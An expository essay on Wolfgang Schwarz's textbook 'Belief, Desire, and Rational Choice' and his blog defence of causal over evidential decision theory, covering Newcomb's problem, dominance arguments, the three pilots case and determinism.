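# Wolfgang Schwarz's decision theory and his textbook "Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice"

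## The textbook and its two definitions of expected utility

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose given what they believe and want, typically when they can't be sure of the outcome. Philosophers in the field split into two main camps. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act whose choice would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act that would lead to the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, defends CDT. He also wrote a free online textbook, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, in which he mostly lays out both sides and leaves his own verdicts for his blog.

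The book grew out of a course of the same name. According to Schwarz's CV, he received his doctorate at Bielefeld in 2006, spent most of the following years at the Australian National University and came to Edinburgh in 2015. He first taught "Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice" in Cologne in the winter of 2009/10, then five times at Edinburgh between 2016 and 2020. In the blog post *Decision theory notes* (2017), he announced a draft textbook that he had written for the course in four months. He posted a revised version in 2022 and said in *Revised decision theory notes* that it had lots of small improvements.

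The current version has eleven chapters. The first explains how to model a choice. The next three deal with belief, including why degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability and how they should respond to evidence. Three more deal with desire, including whether one can measure it through preferences. Chapter 8 covers the arguments for maximising expected utility, chapter 9 covers the dispute between EDT and CDT, and the last two chapters cover game theory and the limits of real agents. Schwarz deliberately treats probabilities and utilities at length, and in the 2017 post he named this as the main difference from other textbooks. He wrote that the plausibility of the advice to maximise expected utility depends on whether utility means personal welfare, a pattern in someone's choices, or something one takes as basic.

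### Credence, utility and what counts as an outcome

In one of the book's first examples, someone finds a mushroom that is either a tasty paddy straw or a deadly death cap. Eating it and leaving it are the *acts*. The two possible species are the *states*, which determine the *outcome* of each act. The finder has a credence (Cr) in each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility (U) for each outcome, which measures how much they want it. Suppose their credence in paddy straw is 0.8, and the utilities are +1 for a good meal, −1 for staying hungry and −100 for death. Eating the mushroom then has an expected utility of 0.8·1 + 0.2·(−100) = −19.2. Leaving it has an expected utility of −1, so they should leave it, even though eating it would probably turn out fine.

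In general, if act A leads to outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ in states S₁, …, Sₙ, then

EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ).

Schwarz uses the name "MEU Principle" for the claim that rational agents choose an act with the greatest expected utility. The principle is about which acts to choose, and he stresses in chapter 11 that agents don't have to calculate expected utilities.

Schwarz compares credence and utility to mass and force in Newton's physics. Newton never defined "force"; the word gets its meaning from the role forces play in his laws. Similarly, credence is roughly how an agent takes the world to be and utility is roughly how they would like it to be, and both notions become more precise as the theory develops.

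In chapter 5, Schwarz lets utility cover everything that motivates an agent, from bodily cravings to moral commitments, including motives the agent is unaware of. Utility in this sense is different from pleasure, welfare or money. All of these motives go into a single number because the agent has to make a single choice and can't pick one act on moral grounds and a different one on emotional grounds. A mother who accepts hardship for her children's sake may well be maximising her utility while lowering her own welfare.

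How an outcome came about can matter too. In Schwarz's example, Emily can't decide between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. If utility attaches only to mugs and money, her refusal makes no sense. Her indifference in the shop means that the mugs are equally good to her, so she should accept the swap for the extra pound. But her refusal makes sense if she also cares about not giving up what she already owns.

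Economists and psychologists mostly allow outcomes to include only a restricted list of features, a doctrine that Schwarz named "localism" in *Localism in decision theory* (2017). In the extreme version, the list contains only money, while milder versions may add social status or well-being. Localists leave out such things as the act that produced the outcome or the alternatives the agent passed up, and several famous counterexamples to expected utility theory depend on these omissions.

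One comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In the version Schwarz gives in chapter 8, an urn contains 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue, and there are two separate choices to make:

| Choice | Lottery | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | £0 | £1000 | £1000 |
| One | B | £0 | £1200 | £0 |
| Two | C | £1000 | £1000 | £1000 |
| Two | D | £1000 | £1200 | £0 |

Many people prefer B to A but C to D. If utility depends on money alone, the preference for B requires 0.19·U(£1200) + 0.01·U(£0) to be greater than 0.2·U(£1000), and the preference for C requires it to be smaller, so no assignment of utilities fits both. But someone who dislikes risk won't regard the £0 from B and the £0 from D as the same outcome, since they turned down a sure thing only if they chose D. If the outcomes include this difference, both preferences can be consistent with maximizing expected utility.

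Schwarz handles an example from the economist Mark Machina in the same way. A mother would rather toss a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat than give it directly to either one. If all that counts is which child gets the treat, the coin toss is worth the average of the two direct gifts, so it can't be better than both. If she also values fairness, the toss can easily be worth more than either gift, and Schwarz thinks it would be absurd to call her irrational for that.

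An obvious worry is that this makes the theory empty. The philosopher Lara Buchak, whom Schwarz reads as a defender of localism, points out that one can invent desires to justify any behaviour. Schwarz agrees, but he answered in the 2017 post that the theory is about what people with given beliefs and desires should choose, and that it works just as well for this without localism. In the book he adds that we often know a good deal about what people believe and want. Players in a world chess tournament want to win and can see the board, so we can tell when a move doesn't serve their goals. This seems right to me as far as advice is concerned, though it means that behaviour alone could never refute the theory.

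Schwarz admits that there is also a drawback. John von Neumann's classic method measures utility by how an agent ranks outcomes against lotteries over other outcomes. Suppose one of the mother's outcomes is that her daughter gets the treat without any chance process. No lottery could produce that outcome, so the method fails, and with it a popular argument for the MEU Principle. In place of von Neumann's method, Schwarz prefers a construction by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, in which agents rank arbitrary propositions instead of lotteries.

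He has since become more conciliatory towards the economists, but not on the substance. In 2017 he found it puzzling that anyone thought localism was a good idea. By 2022, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, he considered the disagreement largely verbal, because economists want to derive laws of consumer behaviour while he wants a general account of how to pursue whatever goals one has. Yet in the same post he rejected even John Broome's proposal to distinguish two outcomes only if it could be rational to prefer one to the other. Schwarz thinks that someone who acts on a silly preference has chosen correctly in light of a bad desire.

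### Independent in which sense?

The definition of expected utility gives sensible results only if the states are independent of the acts. Schwarz illustrates this with a student who is deciding whether to study for an exam and uses "will pass" and "won't pass" as her states. The table shows her utilities and her credence in each state given each act.

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | no fun: U = 1, Cr = 0.9 | no fun: U = −8, Cr = 0.1 |
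| Don't study | fun: U = 5, Cr = 0.2 | fun: U = −2, Cr = 0.8 |

Not studying looks better on the utilities alone, whether she passes (5 against 1) or fails (−2 against −8). But her passing depends on whether she studies.

In chapter 9 Schwarz explains that the definition above yields EDT if states must be probabilistically independent of acts, and CDT if they must be causally independent. A state S is *probabilistically* independent of an act A if Cr(S/A) = Cr(S), so that learning of the act would not change the agent's credence in the state. It is *causally* independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. Supporters of each theory think the other side is making something like the student's mistake.

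One can also keep the student's states and let their probabilities vary with the act, as in the table. Studying then gets 1·0.9 + (−8)·0.1 = 0.1, and not studying gets 5·0.2 + (−2)·0.8 = −0.6. She should study. The general formula is

evidential EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁/A) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ/A).

Cr(S/A) is ordinary conditional probability: the agent's credence in S after adding A to their beliefs. Schwarz calls this supposing A *indicatively*. For CDT he uses *subjunctive* supposition, written with two strokes. Cr(S//A) is the agent's credence that S would be the case if A were the case, and

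causal EU(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁//A) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ//A).

His example of the difference is a German atomic bomb. If we suppose indicatively that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using them, maybe sabotage, because we know that he never did. If we suppose subjunctively that the German programme had succeeded, we conclude that Hitler would probably have used the bomb and might have won the war. In the subjunctive case we imagine a world much like ours up to the relevant time, which then departs just enough to let the programme succeed and afterwards follows the laws of nature. We can't simply calculate Cr(S//A) from an agent's ordinary credences in A and S, because what would happen also depends on the laws and on other particular facts. Schwarz leaves it open whether this version of CDT is equivalent to the one with causally independent states.

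For the student both formulas presumably give the same answer, since studying really does help. They give different answers when an act is merely a sign of something good. Suppose, in a variant that isn't in the book, that a conscientious temperament makes people study and also makes them pass, while studying itself has no effect on whether they pass. The student's conditional credences can stay at 0.9 and 0.2, so studying still has the higher evidential expected utility. But her probability of passing is the same number p on the subjunctive supposition that she studies and on the subjunctive supposition that she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 9p − 8 and not studying 7p − 2, which is greater whatever p is. Newcomb's problem, where someone has filled a box on the basis of a prediction of one's choice, has the same structure.

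### Three advantages of EDT

Before turning to such cases, Schwarz lists three advantages of the evidential approach. One is that it doesn't rely on causation. Probabilistic independence has a precise definition, whereas philosophers have long found the notion of a cause obscure, and Bertrand Russell wanted to banish the word from philosophy.

Schwarz responds in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2021), the first of a series of posts on a book-length defence of EDT by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Schwarz shares Ahmed's distrust of causation as a basic ingredient of reality, but he denies that CDT needs causation to be basic. He prefers the formulation that uses subjunctive supposition. He uses a causal notion only in his rough sketch of how such suppositions work (keep fixed whatever is causally independent of the choice), and he isn't convinced that a better analysis would still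 contain it. He may be right, but until someone supplies that analysis, Cr(S//A) remains much less clear than Cr(S/A).

EDT is also easier to apply, though this is less of an advantage than it looks because CDT has a state-free formula as well. In EDT, one can list the outcomes an act might have and weight the utility of each by Cr(O/A), without identifying any states, independent or not. Suppose you can choose between £10 for sure and a coin flip for £20 or nothing, and nobody will flip the coin if you take the £10. It's hard to say what the states are here, but the calculation is trivial without them, and if utility equals money, both options have an expected utility of 10. CDT's state-free formula uses Cr(O//A) in place of Cr(O/A). Suppose a coin toss has already determined whether a box contains £1,000,000 or nothing. If you were to take the box, you would get whatever is inside, so each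 amount has probability 0.5 on that supposition.

The remaining advantage is more theoretical: an act's evidential expected utility is equal to its utility. This follows from the book's one substantive rule for utilities, which is due to Jeffrey. If A and B can't both be true, then

U(A or B) = U(A)·Cr(A / A or B) + U(B)·Cr(B / A or B).

Suppose you would love a picnic in Alder Park and merely like one in Buckeye Park. The news that it will be in one of the two is then worth something in between, and closer to the value of whichever park is more likely. Now divide an act A into cases, using states S₁, …, Sₙ of which exactly one must be true. Jeffrey's rule entails

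U(A) = U(A and S₁)·Cr(S₁/A) + … + U(A and Sₙ)·Cr(Sₙ/A).

In an adequate decision matrix, the act and the state together settle everything the agent cares about, so U(A and Sᵢ) = U(Oᵢ). If the states are also probabilistically independent of the act, Cr(Sᵢ/A) = Cr(Sᵢ). Substituting both gives

U(A) = U(O₁)·Cr(S₁) + … + U(Oₙ)·Cr(Sₙ),

which is the evidential expected utility of A.

For a supporter of EDT, then, the MEU Principle means choosing an act one desires at least as much as any alternative. Supporters of CDT have to say that rational agents sometimes choose a less desirable act over a more desirable one. In the book, Schwarz concedes that EDT looks more plausible here, on the face of it.

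On his blog, Schwarz disputed Ahmed's argument that EDT is simpler than CDT. Ahmed starts from a preference relation that conforms to Jeffrey's theory, which lets him state EDT in one line: choose an option that you weakly prefer to all the others. CDT looks cumbersome in those terms because it needs very detailed hypotheses about how likely each option is to lead to each outcome. Schwarz replied that EDT comes out simple because Jeffrey's preferences compare propositions by their value as news. One could equally start, as James Joyce did in 1999, with a causal preference relation, which obeys different axioms and compares propositions by how good it would be if they were true. CDT could then be stated in one line, and evidential expected utility would take laborious calculation. Schwarz concluded "It's a tie", although he went on to grant that EDT is conceptually simpler and that this is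 a point in its favour.

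## Newcomb's problem and why he takes both boxes

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, you face a transparent box containing £1000 and an opaque blue box. You can take just the blue box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Last night, a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. She has made this prediction for many people before you and has almost always been right. You care only about getting as much money as possible.

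Suppose you are 95% confident that her prediction is correct, and your utility is proportional to money. EDT uses credences conditional on the act, so

evidential EU(one box) = 1,000,000·0.95 + 0·0.05 = 950,000

evidential EU(two boxes) = 1,001,000·0.05 + 1000·0.95 = 51,000.

One-boxing easily has the higher evidential expected utility. With these sums, this holds whenever your confidence in the demon's prediction exceeds 50.05%, so she only has to be slightly better than chance.

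CDT holds the contents of the blue box fixed. Let p be your credence that the million is in there. Your choice can't affect this, so p stays the same whichever act you subjunctively suppose:

causal EU(one box) = 1,000,000p

causal EU(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1000.

Two-boxing comes out £1000 ahead whatever p is.

Schwarz gives no verdict on Newcomb's problem in the textbook, where he notes that philosophers have argued about it for over 50 years without consensus. But in a 2019 blog post, *Why would you do that?*, he called two-boxing "clearly the right answer".

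### Dominance and the better-informed friend

The simplest argument for two-boxing starts from the fact that the contents of the blue box are settled. If the million is there, taking both boxes gets you £1,001,000 instead of £1,000,000. If it isn't, you get £1000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing is therefore *dominant*, meaning that it is better in every state. Unlike the student's exam result, the contents of the box don't depend on what you do now. In another post from his series on Ahmed's book, Schwarz formulated the principle behind the argument: you shouldn't choose an act if you know it would make you worse off than some alternative you can identify.

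Suppose a friend who helped the demon prepare the boxes has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. If the blue box is empty, she will signal to take both, so that you get at least the £1000. If it contains the million, she will also signal to take both. It seems that you should follow the advice of a trusted friend who knows more than you do. But you already know what her advice will be, so you can follow it without looking at the signal, even if no such friend exists.

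In the textbook, Schwarz attributes this argument to two-boxers. In *Preference Reflection* (2021), he said he finds it persuasive and stated its general premise: if you prefer A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Here the question is what the blue box contains. A supporter of EDT will want both boxes whichever answer she is told. If she had already registered a choice of one box, she would pay a small fee to change it. So before she learns the answer, she prefers a plan (take one box and stick with it) that she knows she wouldn't carry out.

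Schwarz also appeals to what is best in light of all the facts. We normally have to go by expected utility because we don't know which act is best in that sense. In Newcomb's problem we do know, since two-boxing is better whatever the opaque box contains. In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism* (2018), he applied this idea to morality. Suppose the boxes contain moral value instead of money, and the agent cares about nothing else. She knows that she morally ought to take both boxes, in the sense of "ought" that takes into account every fact, known or unknown. Yet according to EDT it would be irrational for her to do so. Schwarz concedes that this isn't a contradiction, but he finds it unappealing.

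Ahmed resists the friend argument by denying that any act is best in light of all the facts. Schwarz replies that the argument doesn't need such a broad idea, because it also works with an ordinary question about a box. Evidentialists still have to explain what is wrong with the premise in that case.

Supporters of EDT can point out that the premise is false if "prefer" means "would rather hear the news that". Given either hypothesis about the blue box, two-boxing is better news by £1000, but it is much worse news overall because it makes it likely that the box is empty. Schwarz accepts this and takes it to show that how choiceworthy an act is differs from how welcome the news of it would be, which supporters of EDT deny. The friend argument will therefore persuade someone who finds the premise plausible before taking sides, but probably nobody else.

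Ahmed has also offered a counterexample meant to be intuitive. You can spend your money on a suit of armour for tomorrow's battle or on drink. The armour would greatly improve your chance of survival, so you should buy it. But if a time traveller first told you whether you would survive, you would prefer the drink whatever the answer. If you were going to die, the armour would be a waste of money, and if you were going to live, you wouldn't need it.

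Schwarz isn't convinced. Suppose you have been told that you will die, and you decide against the armour. You should then think it quite likely that you will die from a blow that armour would have stopped, so you could hardly be content with your decision. If you had decided to buy the armour, you would expect to die wearing it and would wish you had bought the drink. So on his view it isn't true that you prefer the drink whichever answer you get, and the example doesn't refute the premise. He suspects that people's intuitions about the armour divide in the same way as their intuitions about Newcomb's problem, in which case the example doesn't advance the debate. He also admitted that he had no proof to hand that CDT always satisfies the premise, only a vague memory of having once worked one out.

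One of the textbook's exercises shows how odd EDT can look here. The demon threatens to reveal what is in the blue box unless you pay her £100,000. If you see the contents, you will take both boxes whatever they are, and two-boxing is worth 51,000. If you pay, you will take one box, which is worth 950,000 − 100,000 = 850,000. So under EDT you should pay not to see the contents. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Ian Wells considers a similar case with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and finds that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000. But he points out that evidentialists who pay a modest fee still end up richer, on average, than causalists who look.

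### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Nearly everyone who took one box got a million, while nearly everyone who took both got a thousand. Two-boxers therefore have to explain why they do worse if their choice is the rational one.

The standard reply, which Wells traces to Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, is that one-boxers were given better options. A one-boxer who got the million in effect had a choice between £1,000,000 and £1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. A two-boxer who got £1000 had a choice between that and nothing. The textbook attributes this reply to "those who advocate two-boxing" and adds a comparison with business-class passengers, who are generally richer than people in economy, although flying business class wouldn't make you rich. In *Why ain'cha rich?* (2021), Schwarz gave the same reply in his own name, with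 a similar comparison. He holds that practical rationality is all about making the best of the options you are given, whereas Ahmed had said that what you could have got by choosing differently was beside the point.

One might object that even a supporter of EDT wouldn't recommend First Class, because buying an expensive ticket is no evidence of wealth to a passenger who knows her own bank balance. Schwarz grants that no existing decision theory recommends it. He uses the comparison only to show that "the people who do this are rich" is a bad reason for doing it.

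*Poor one-boxers* (2012) gives a more elaborate example. You receive a daily pension and care only about what you can spend today. The pension is $1000 if you took both boxes yesterday, and $100 if you took one. After being paid, you face a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the other. You can't change yesterday's choice and don't care about tomorrow's pension, so EDT still favours taking one box and CDT taking both. On most days, one-boxers have $200 to spend and two-boxers have $1010. The two-boxers could mock the one-boxers for being poor, but that would be just as unfair, since nobody takes two boxes for the sake of the next day's pension.

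Schwarz's best case comes from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, imagines a series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, of which the Yankees win 90%. You must bet on one team in each game:

| | Yankees win (0.9) | Red Sox win (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

The Yankees win with probability 0.9, so betting on them brings in 0.9·1 + 0.1·(−2) = $0.70 per game on average, while betting on the Red Sox brings in 0.9·(−1) + 0.1·2 = −$0.70. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win it. If she says you will win, you get $1 conditional on betting on the Yankees and $2 conditional on betting on the Red Sox. If she says you will lose, the figures are −$2 and −$1. So the Red Sox look better by a dollar whatever she says. A follower of EDT bets on them every time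 and steadily loses money, while a follower of CDT who keeps the probabilities at 0.9 and 0.1 bets on the Yankees and gets richer.

That last step assumes, as Arntzenius states in a footnote, that the causal decision theorist has no opinion about which bet he is going to make. Without this assumption, someone who expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that he will lose should infer that the Red Sox will win, and will want to switch. Wells calls the argument ingenious but "subtly unsound".

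Wells offers a replacement in which everyone has the same opportunities. A fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6000 or a bill for $4000, and you can take the box for free or pay $3000 for the same box. Taking it for free is worth $1000 on average. A light depends partly on the contents of the box and partly on a prediction of whether you will pay. Wells sets up the correlations so that an evidentialist who sees the light will pay the $3000, whether the light is on or off. She can foresee this, so she pays $2000 to avoid looking and then takes the box for free, losing $1000 on average. Someone who looks at the light and then takes the box for free faces the same odds about its contents and gains $1000 on average.

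Brian Weatherson doubts that such comparisons can settle much. In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024), he observes that for almost any two theories, there are cases where the first does better on average than the second. He too describes a case where EDT predictably does worse.

### Who faces the same choice?

Ahmed argues that in the baseball case we should go by what the agent could foresee given her information. Someone who has been told that she will win can foresee winning, and a winning bet on the Red Sox pays more. Schwarz objects that Ahmed calculates what is foreseeable with ordinary conditional probabilities, so this test of a decision rule amounts to asking whether the rule agrees with EDT.

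He then looks for the source of the disagreement. At an imaginary dinner, known supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while known supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but we can't conclude anything about decision theory from this because the two groups didn't face the same choice. Before we can compare how well people do, we have to decide when two people count as facing the same choice.

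In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz describes a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One contains $1000. The other contains a million if the demon predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would take both. Here supporters of EDT and CDT agree that you should take both, because once you can see the contents, your choice is no longer evidence about them. Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), you should choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure outputs wherever it is used or predicted. Supporters of FDT take one box and usually get the million.

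Does someone who sees a million face the same choice as someone who sees an empty box? The 2021 post contains three different standards, and they disagree about who does better:

| Two people face the same choice if they share | Supporter | Who does better, opaque box | Who does better, transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same information | Ahmed | one-boxers | two-boxers |
| the same facts outside their control | Schwarz | two-boxers | two-boxers |
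| the same general type of situation | FDT | one-boxers | one-boxers |

Schwarz thinks we should compare people whose boxes have the same contents. Among them, two-boxers always get $1000 more. He is unsure how supporters of functional decision theory would define a type of situation in general.

Ahmed had complained that nobody could justify Schwarz's way of counting without begging the question. Schwarz agreed. He has no neutral justification for his standard, but neither Ahmed nor the supporters of FDT have one for theirs. He concluded that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments always beg the question. This concession means he can't use the baseball bet to show that EDT is wrong, only to argue against evidentialists who take their own success in Newcomb's problem as proof that they are right. His positive case for two-boxing has to come from dominance and the friend.

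### Committing yourself in advance

When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, he noticed that few of the one-boxers were evidentialists. Many of them agreed, after some discussion, that their reasoning also supports taking one box when both are transparent. They thought that committing yourself to one-boxing makes it likely you will find the million.

He responded in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022). If you know about the problem before the demon makes her prediction, and you can commit yourself to taking one box, you should. Everyone accepts this, including supporters of CDT, because at that point your commitment affects what goes into the box. A commitment, in his sense, turns your later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making any decision when the boxes arrive. So a rational agent might end up with one box, although Schwarz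 thinks nobody can rationally *decide* to take just one. He is somewhat sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent would be able to commit themselves in this way.

In the standard problem, you learn of the prediction too late to influence it. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn thinks we should all commit ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever face the problem. Schwarz replies with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same, but this demon has tried to find out what you would do in the *original* problem, and she puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if you would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, but people committed to one-boxing in the original problem get $1,000, while people who would two-box in it get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that either demon is more far-fetched, so without more information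 we can't say which disposition would serve us better.

A reader objected in April 2023 that we constantly meet people who reward trustworthiness but rarely meet vengeful demons. Schwarz didn't dispute this outright. He replied that Newcomb-like problems might be common if people cared only about money or years in prison, but that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and each other. Someone who values keeping her word can therefore be trustworthy without a new decision theory.

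### More realistic cases

Schwarz doesn't think it matters much whether Newcomb's problem could easily arise, as long as we understand what it would involve, but he doesn't find it all that unrealistic either. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (2021) proposes a set-up in which you have swallowed a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter tells you that you faced the same choice under the same pill yesterday, and that he has filled today's opaque box based on what you did then. The set-up only requires that you believe him, and Schwarz thinks many people would be more than 80% confident if they had seen the experimenter correctly predict the choices of other people, who could be paid actors.

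The Prisoner's Dilemma is the usual everyday candidate. The police hold you and a partner separately, and each of you can confess or remain silent. In the textbook's version you care only about your own years in prison:

| | Partner confesses | Partner silent |
|---|---|---|
| Confess | −5 | 0 |
| Remain silent | −8 | −1 |

Your partner thinks much as you do, so you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. The evidential expected utility of silence is 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·(−8) = −2.4, and that of confessing is 0.8·(−5) + 0.2·0 = −4, so EDT favours silence. But your choice doesn't influence hers, and confessing gets you a shorter sentence whatever she does, so CDT favours confessing. Ahmed accepts that such cases are realistic, and Schwarz grants that neither answer is obviously wrong. In the extreme case where your partner is your clone, Schwarz thinks you should confess.

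Critics of EDT have often used a medical example in which the right choice is clearer. Suppose that smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a gene causes both. The textbook assigns utility 1 to smoking without cancer, 0 to neither, −9 to both and −10 to cancer without smoking. Smoking therefore adds 1 to your utility whether or not you get cancer. Let your credence in cancer be 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. The evidential expected utility of smoking is then −9·0.8 + 1·0.2 = −7, against −10·0.2 + 0·0.8 = −2 for not smoking. EDT seems to require you to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that you will get cancer.

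Evidentialists answer with the "tickle defence". Presumably the gene makes people smoke by giving them a desire to smoke. If you feel the desire, you already have evidence that you carry the gene, and smoking adds none. Your credence that you carry the gene is then the same conditional on smoking as on not smoking, so EDT also favours smoking.

In 2018 Schwarz thought that Ahmed and Huw Price had argued convincingly that a real conflict of this kind would have to be highly unusual. In 2021 he argued against the assumption that rational people know their own desires. Decision theory requires you to choose what is best given your beliefs and desires, and you can do that without knowing what they are. He described a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know this, and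 you have only a slight preference for smoking. Since all carriers smoke, not smoking would be strong evidence that you don't have the gene. According to EDT, you should therefore refrain, even though smoking would do you no harm. Schwarz wasn't fully convinced that the story is coherent. If it is, he thinks it is a serious problem for EDT, however rare such cases may be.

### The three pilots

The case that gave Schwarz most pause counts against causal decision theory (CDT), the view he defends. In November 2022 a commenter signing as "D" described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. Schwarz replaced the autopilots with people and wrote in the comments that what CDT seems to require of them is "at first glance, perplexing".

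He developed the case in *The three pilots problem for CDT* (2022). You are one of three pilots on a spaceship bound for Betelgeuse. The ship diverts to a nearby service station only if at least two of you vote for it. There is a small chance that cosmic rays have hit a pilot, which would make that pilot vote at random. If a pilot has been hit, it is best to divert for medical treatment, and otherwise to continue. You know that you haven't been hit, and all three of you have the same information and goals.

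Your vote makes a difference only if the other two disagree. In that case the utilities are:

| Your vote | Others disagree, nobody hit | Others disagree, someone hit |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 10 | 0 |
| Divert | 0 | 1 |

Two rational pilots with the same information would presumably disagree only if one of them had been hit, so it seems that you should vote to divert. The others will reason in the same way, so a crew of causal decision theorists will almost always end up at the service station for no reason. Evidentialists would continue to Betelgeuse, since each treats her own vote as a sign of how the others will vote. Schwarz remarked that this feels like a Prisoner's Dilemma even though everyone wants the same thing.

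He found a loophole in the left-hand column. If CDT allows either vote, healthy pilots might disagree, and then continuing is worth 10. So he looked for equilibria, which are voting patterns where no healthy pilot would do better by changing only her own vote. With a 0.01 chance of a hit, he found three. In one, all healthy pilots vote to divert. In the other two, they vote at random, choosing to continue with probability 0.9995 in one and 0.0005 in the other. In both of these, the small chance that healthy pilots will disagree exactly offsets the chance that someone has been hit.

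If rational pilots may aim at any of the three equilibria, you can't tell what the others will do, and Schwarz argues that you should still end up voting to divert. If they must choose the best equilibrium, everyone continues with probability 0.9995 and the ship almost certainly reaches Betelgeuse. Schwarz favours this second rule, though tentatively ("as I think I want").

The rule solves the problem, but it is an addition to CDT. At the good equilibrium, continuing and diverting have the same expected utility for each pilot, so maximising expected utility gives her no reason to continue with probability 0.9995 rather than any other probability. She also needs to know that rationality requires the best equilibrium, and that the other pilots know this too.

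## Counterfactual supposition and unstable choices

Schwarz had to add a rule to causal decision theory (CDT) to get the three pilots to Betelgeuse. Three years earlier, in *Why would you do that?*, he had written that he was generally happy with CDT but worried about how exactly to spell it out. In the version he prefers, which doesn't treat causation as fundamental, you consider what would be the case if you chose each act. The difficulty is working out what would be the case besides the act itself.

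In the 2019 post, he assumes that each complete way the world might be determines how likely various things would be if you were to choose A. If A is tossing a coin, for example, heads and tails might be equally likely. Let w₁, …, wₙ be the worlds you consider possible, and let Pᵢ(S//A) be the probability that S would have if you chose A in world wᵢ. Then

Cr(S//A) = Cr(w₁)·P₁(S//A) + … + Cr(wₙ)·Pₙ(S//A).

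This leaves open where the probabilities Pᵢ come from. In *Subjunctive conditional probability* (2018), Schwarz argued that we need an account of how subjunctive probabilities relate to ordinary ones, even if subjunctive probabilities turn out to be the probabilities of conditionals like "if A were the case, S would be".

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel proposed a stricter conditional, under which something that is actually false counts as what would happen only if the act would cause it. In *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* (2021), Schwarz argued that this restriction is either redundant or makes the weights in an act's expected utility sum to less than 1, which wrongly pulls the result towards 0.

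### Determinism

Suppose determinism is true, so that the laws of nature and the distant past together settle what you will do. If you had done something else, either the laws or the distant past would have been different. Calum McNamara notes in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that it's easy to turn this into counterexamples to classic CDT.

Schwarz discusses two such cases from Ahmed in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (2021). In both, your evidence strongly supports S, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature, and you must either raise or lower your hand. Let DL be the hypothesis that S and the state of the world 10,000 years ago together entail that you will lower your hand.

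In *Past*, you most want DL to be true, but you also like raising your hand. DL is about the state of the world 10,000 years ago, which you can't affect now. Raising your hand would give you pleasure whether DL is true or false, so CDT seems to recommend raising it. Ahmed thinks you should obviously lower your hand, which would make you confident that DL is true.

Schwarz leans towards raising your hand, though he says he has no strong intuitions here. He thinks the case looks like Newcomb's problem, because DL amounts to a prediction that you will lower your hand. It would be good news if this prediction had been made, but you can't control that. Melissa Fusco also highlights the role of laws as predictors when she defends CDT in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*. Schwarz suspects that readers agree with Ahmed because they have a different case in mind. If someone simply watched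 your hand and then paid you for the truth of DL, the payment would depend on your act, and CDT too would favour lowering your hand.

In *Laws*, raising your hand counts as affirming S and lowering it counts as denying S. You want to affirm truths and deny falsehoods. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that you are 99% confident of S wherever logic leaves its truth open. Your chances of giving a correct answer are then:

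| | DL is true | DL is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise (affirm S) | 0 | 0.99 |
| Lower (deny S) | 0.01 | 1 |

If DL is true, S entails that you lower your hand. You could raise it only if S were false, so you would be affirming a falsehood. By lowering it you would probably deny a truth, but there is a small chance that S is false and your denial correct. If DL is false, you could lower your hand only if S were false, so your denial would certainly be correct, while raising your hand would only probably be correct. Lowering it is better whether or not DL is true, so CDT seems to tell you to deny laws you are almost certain of.

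Here Schwarz agrees with Ahmed that you should surely affirm S. In *Decision-making under determinism* (2014), he had already shown how strange the alternative is, using the example of a scientist who has just denied a well-supported theory. She has to tell her colleague that she does believe the theory, but that it would have been false if she had affirmed it.

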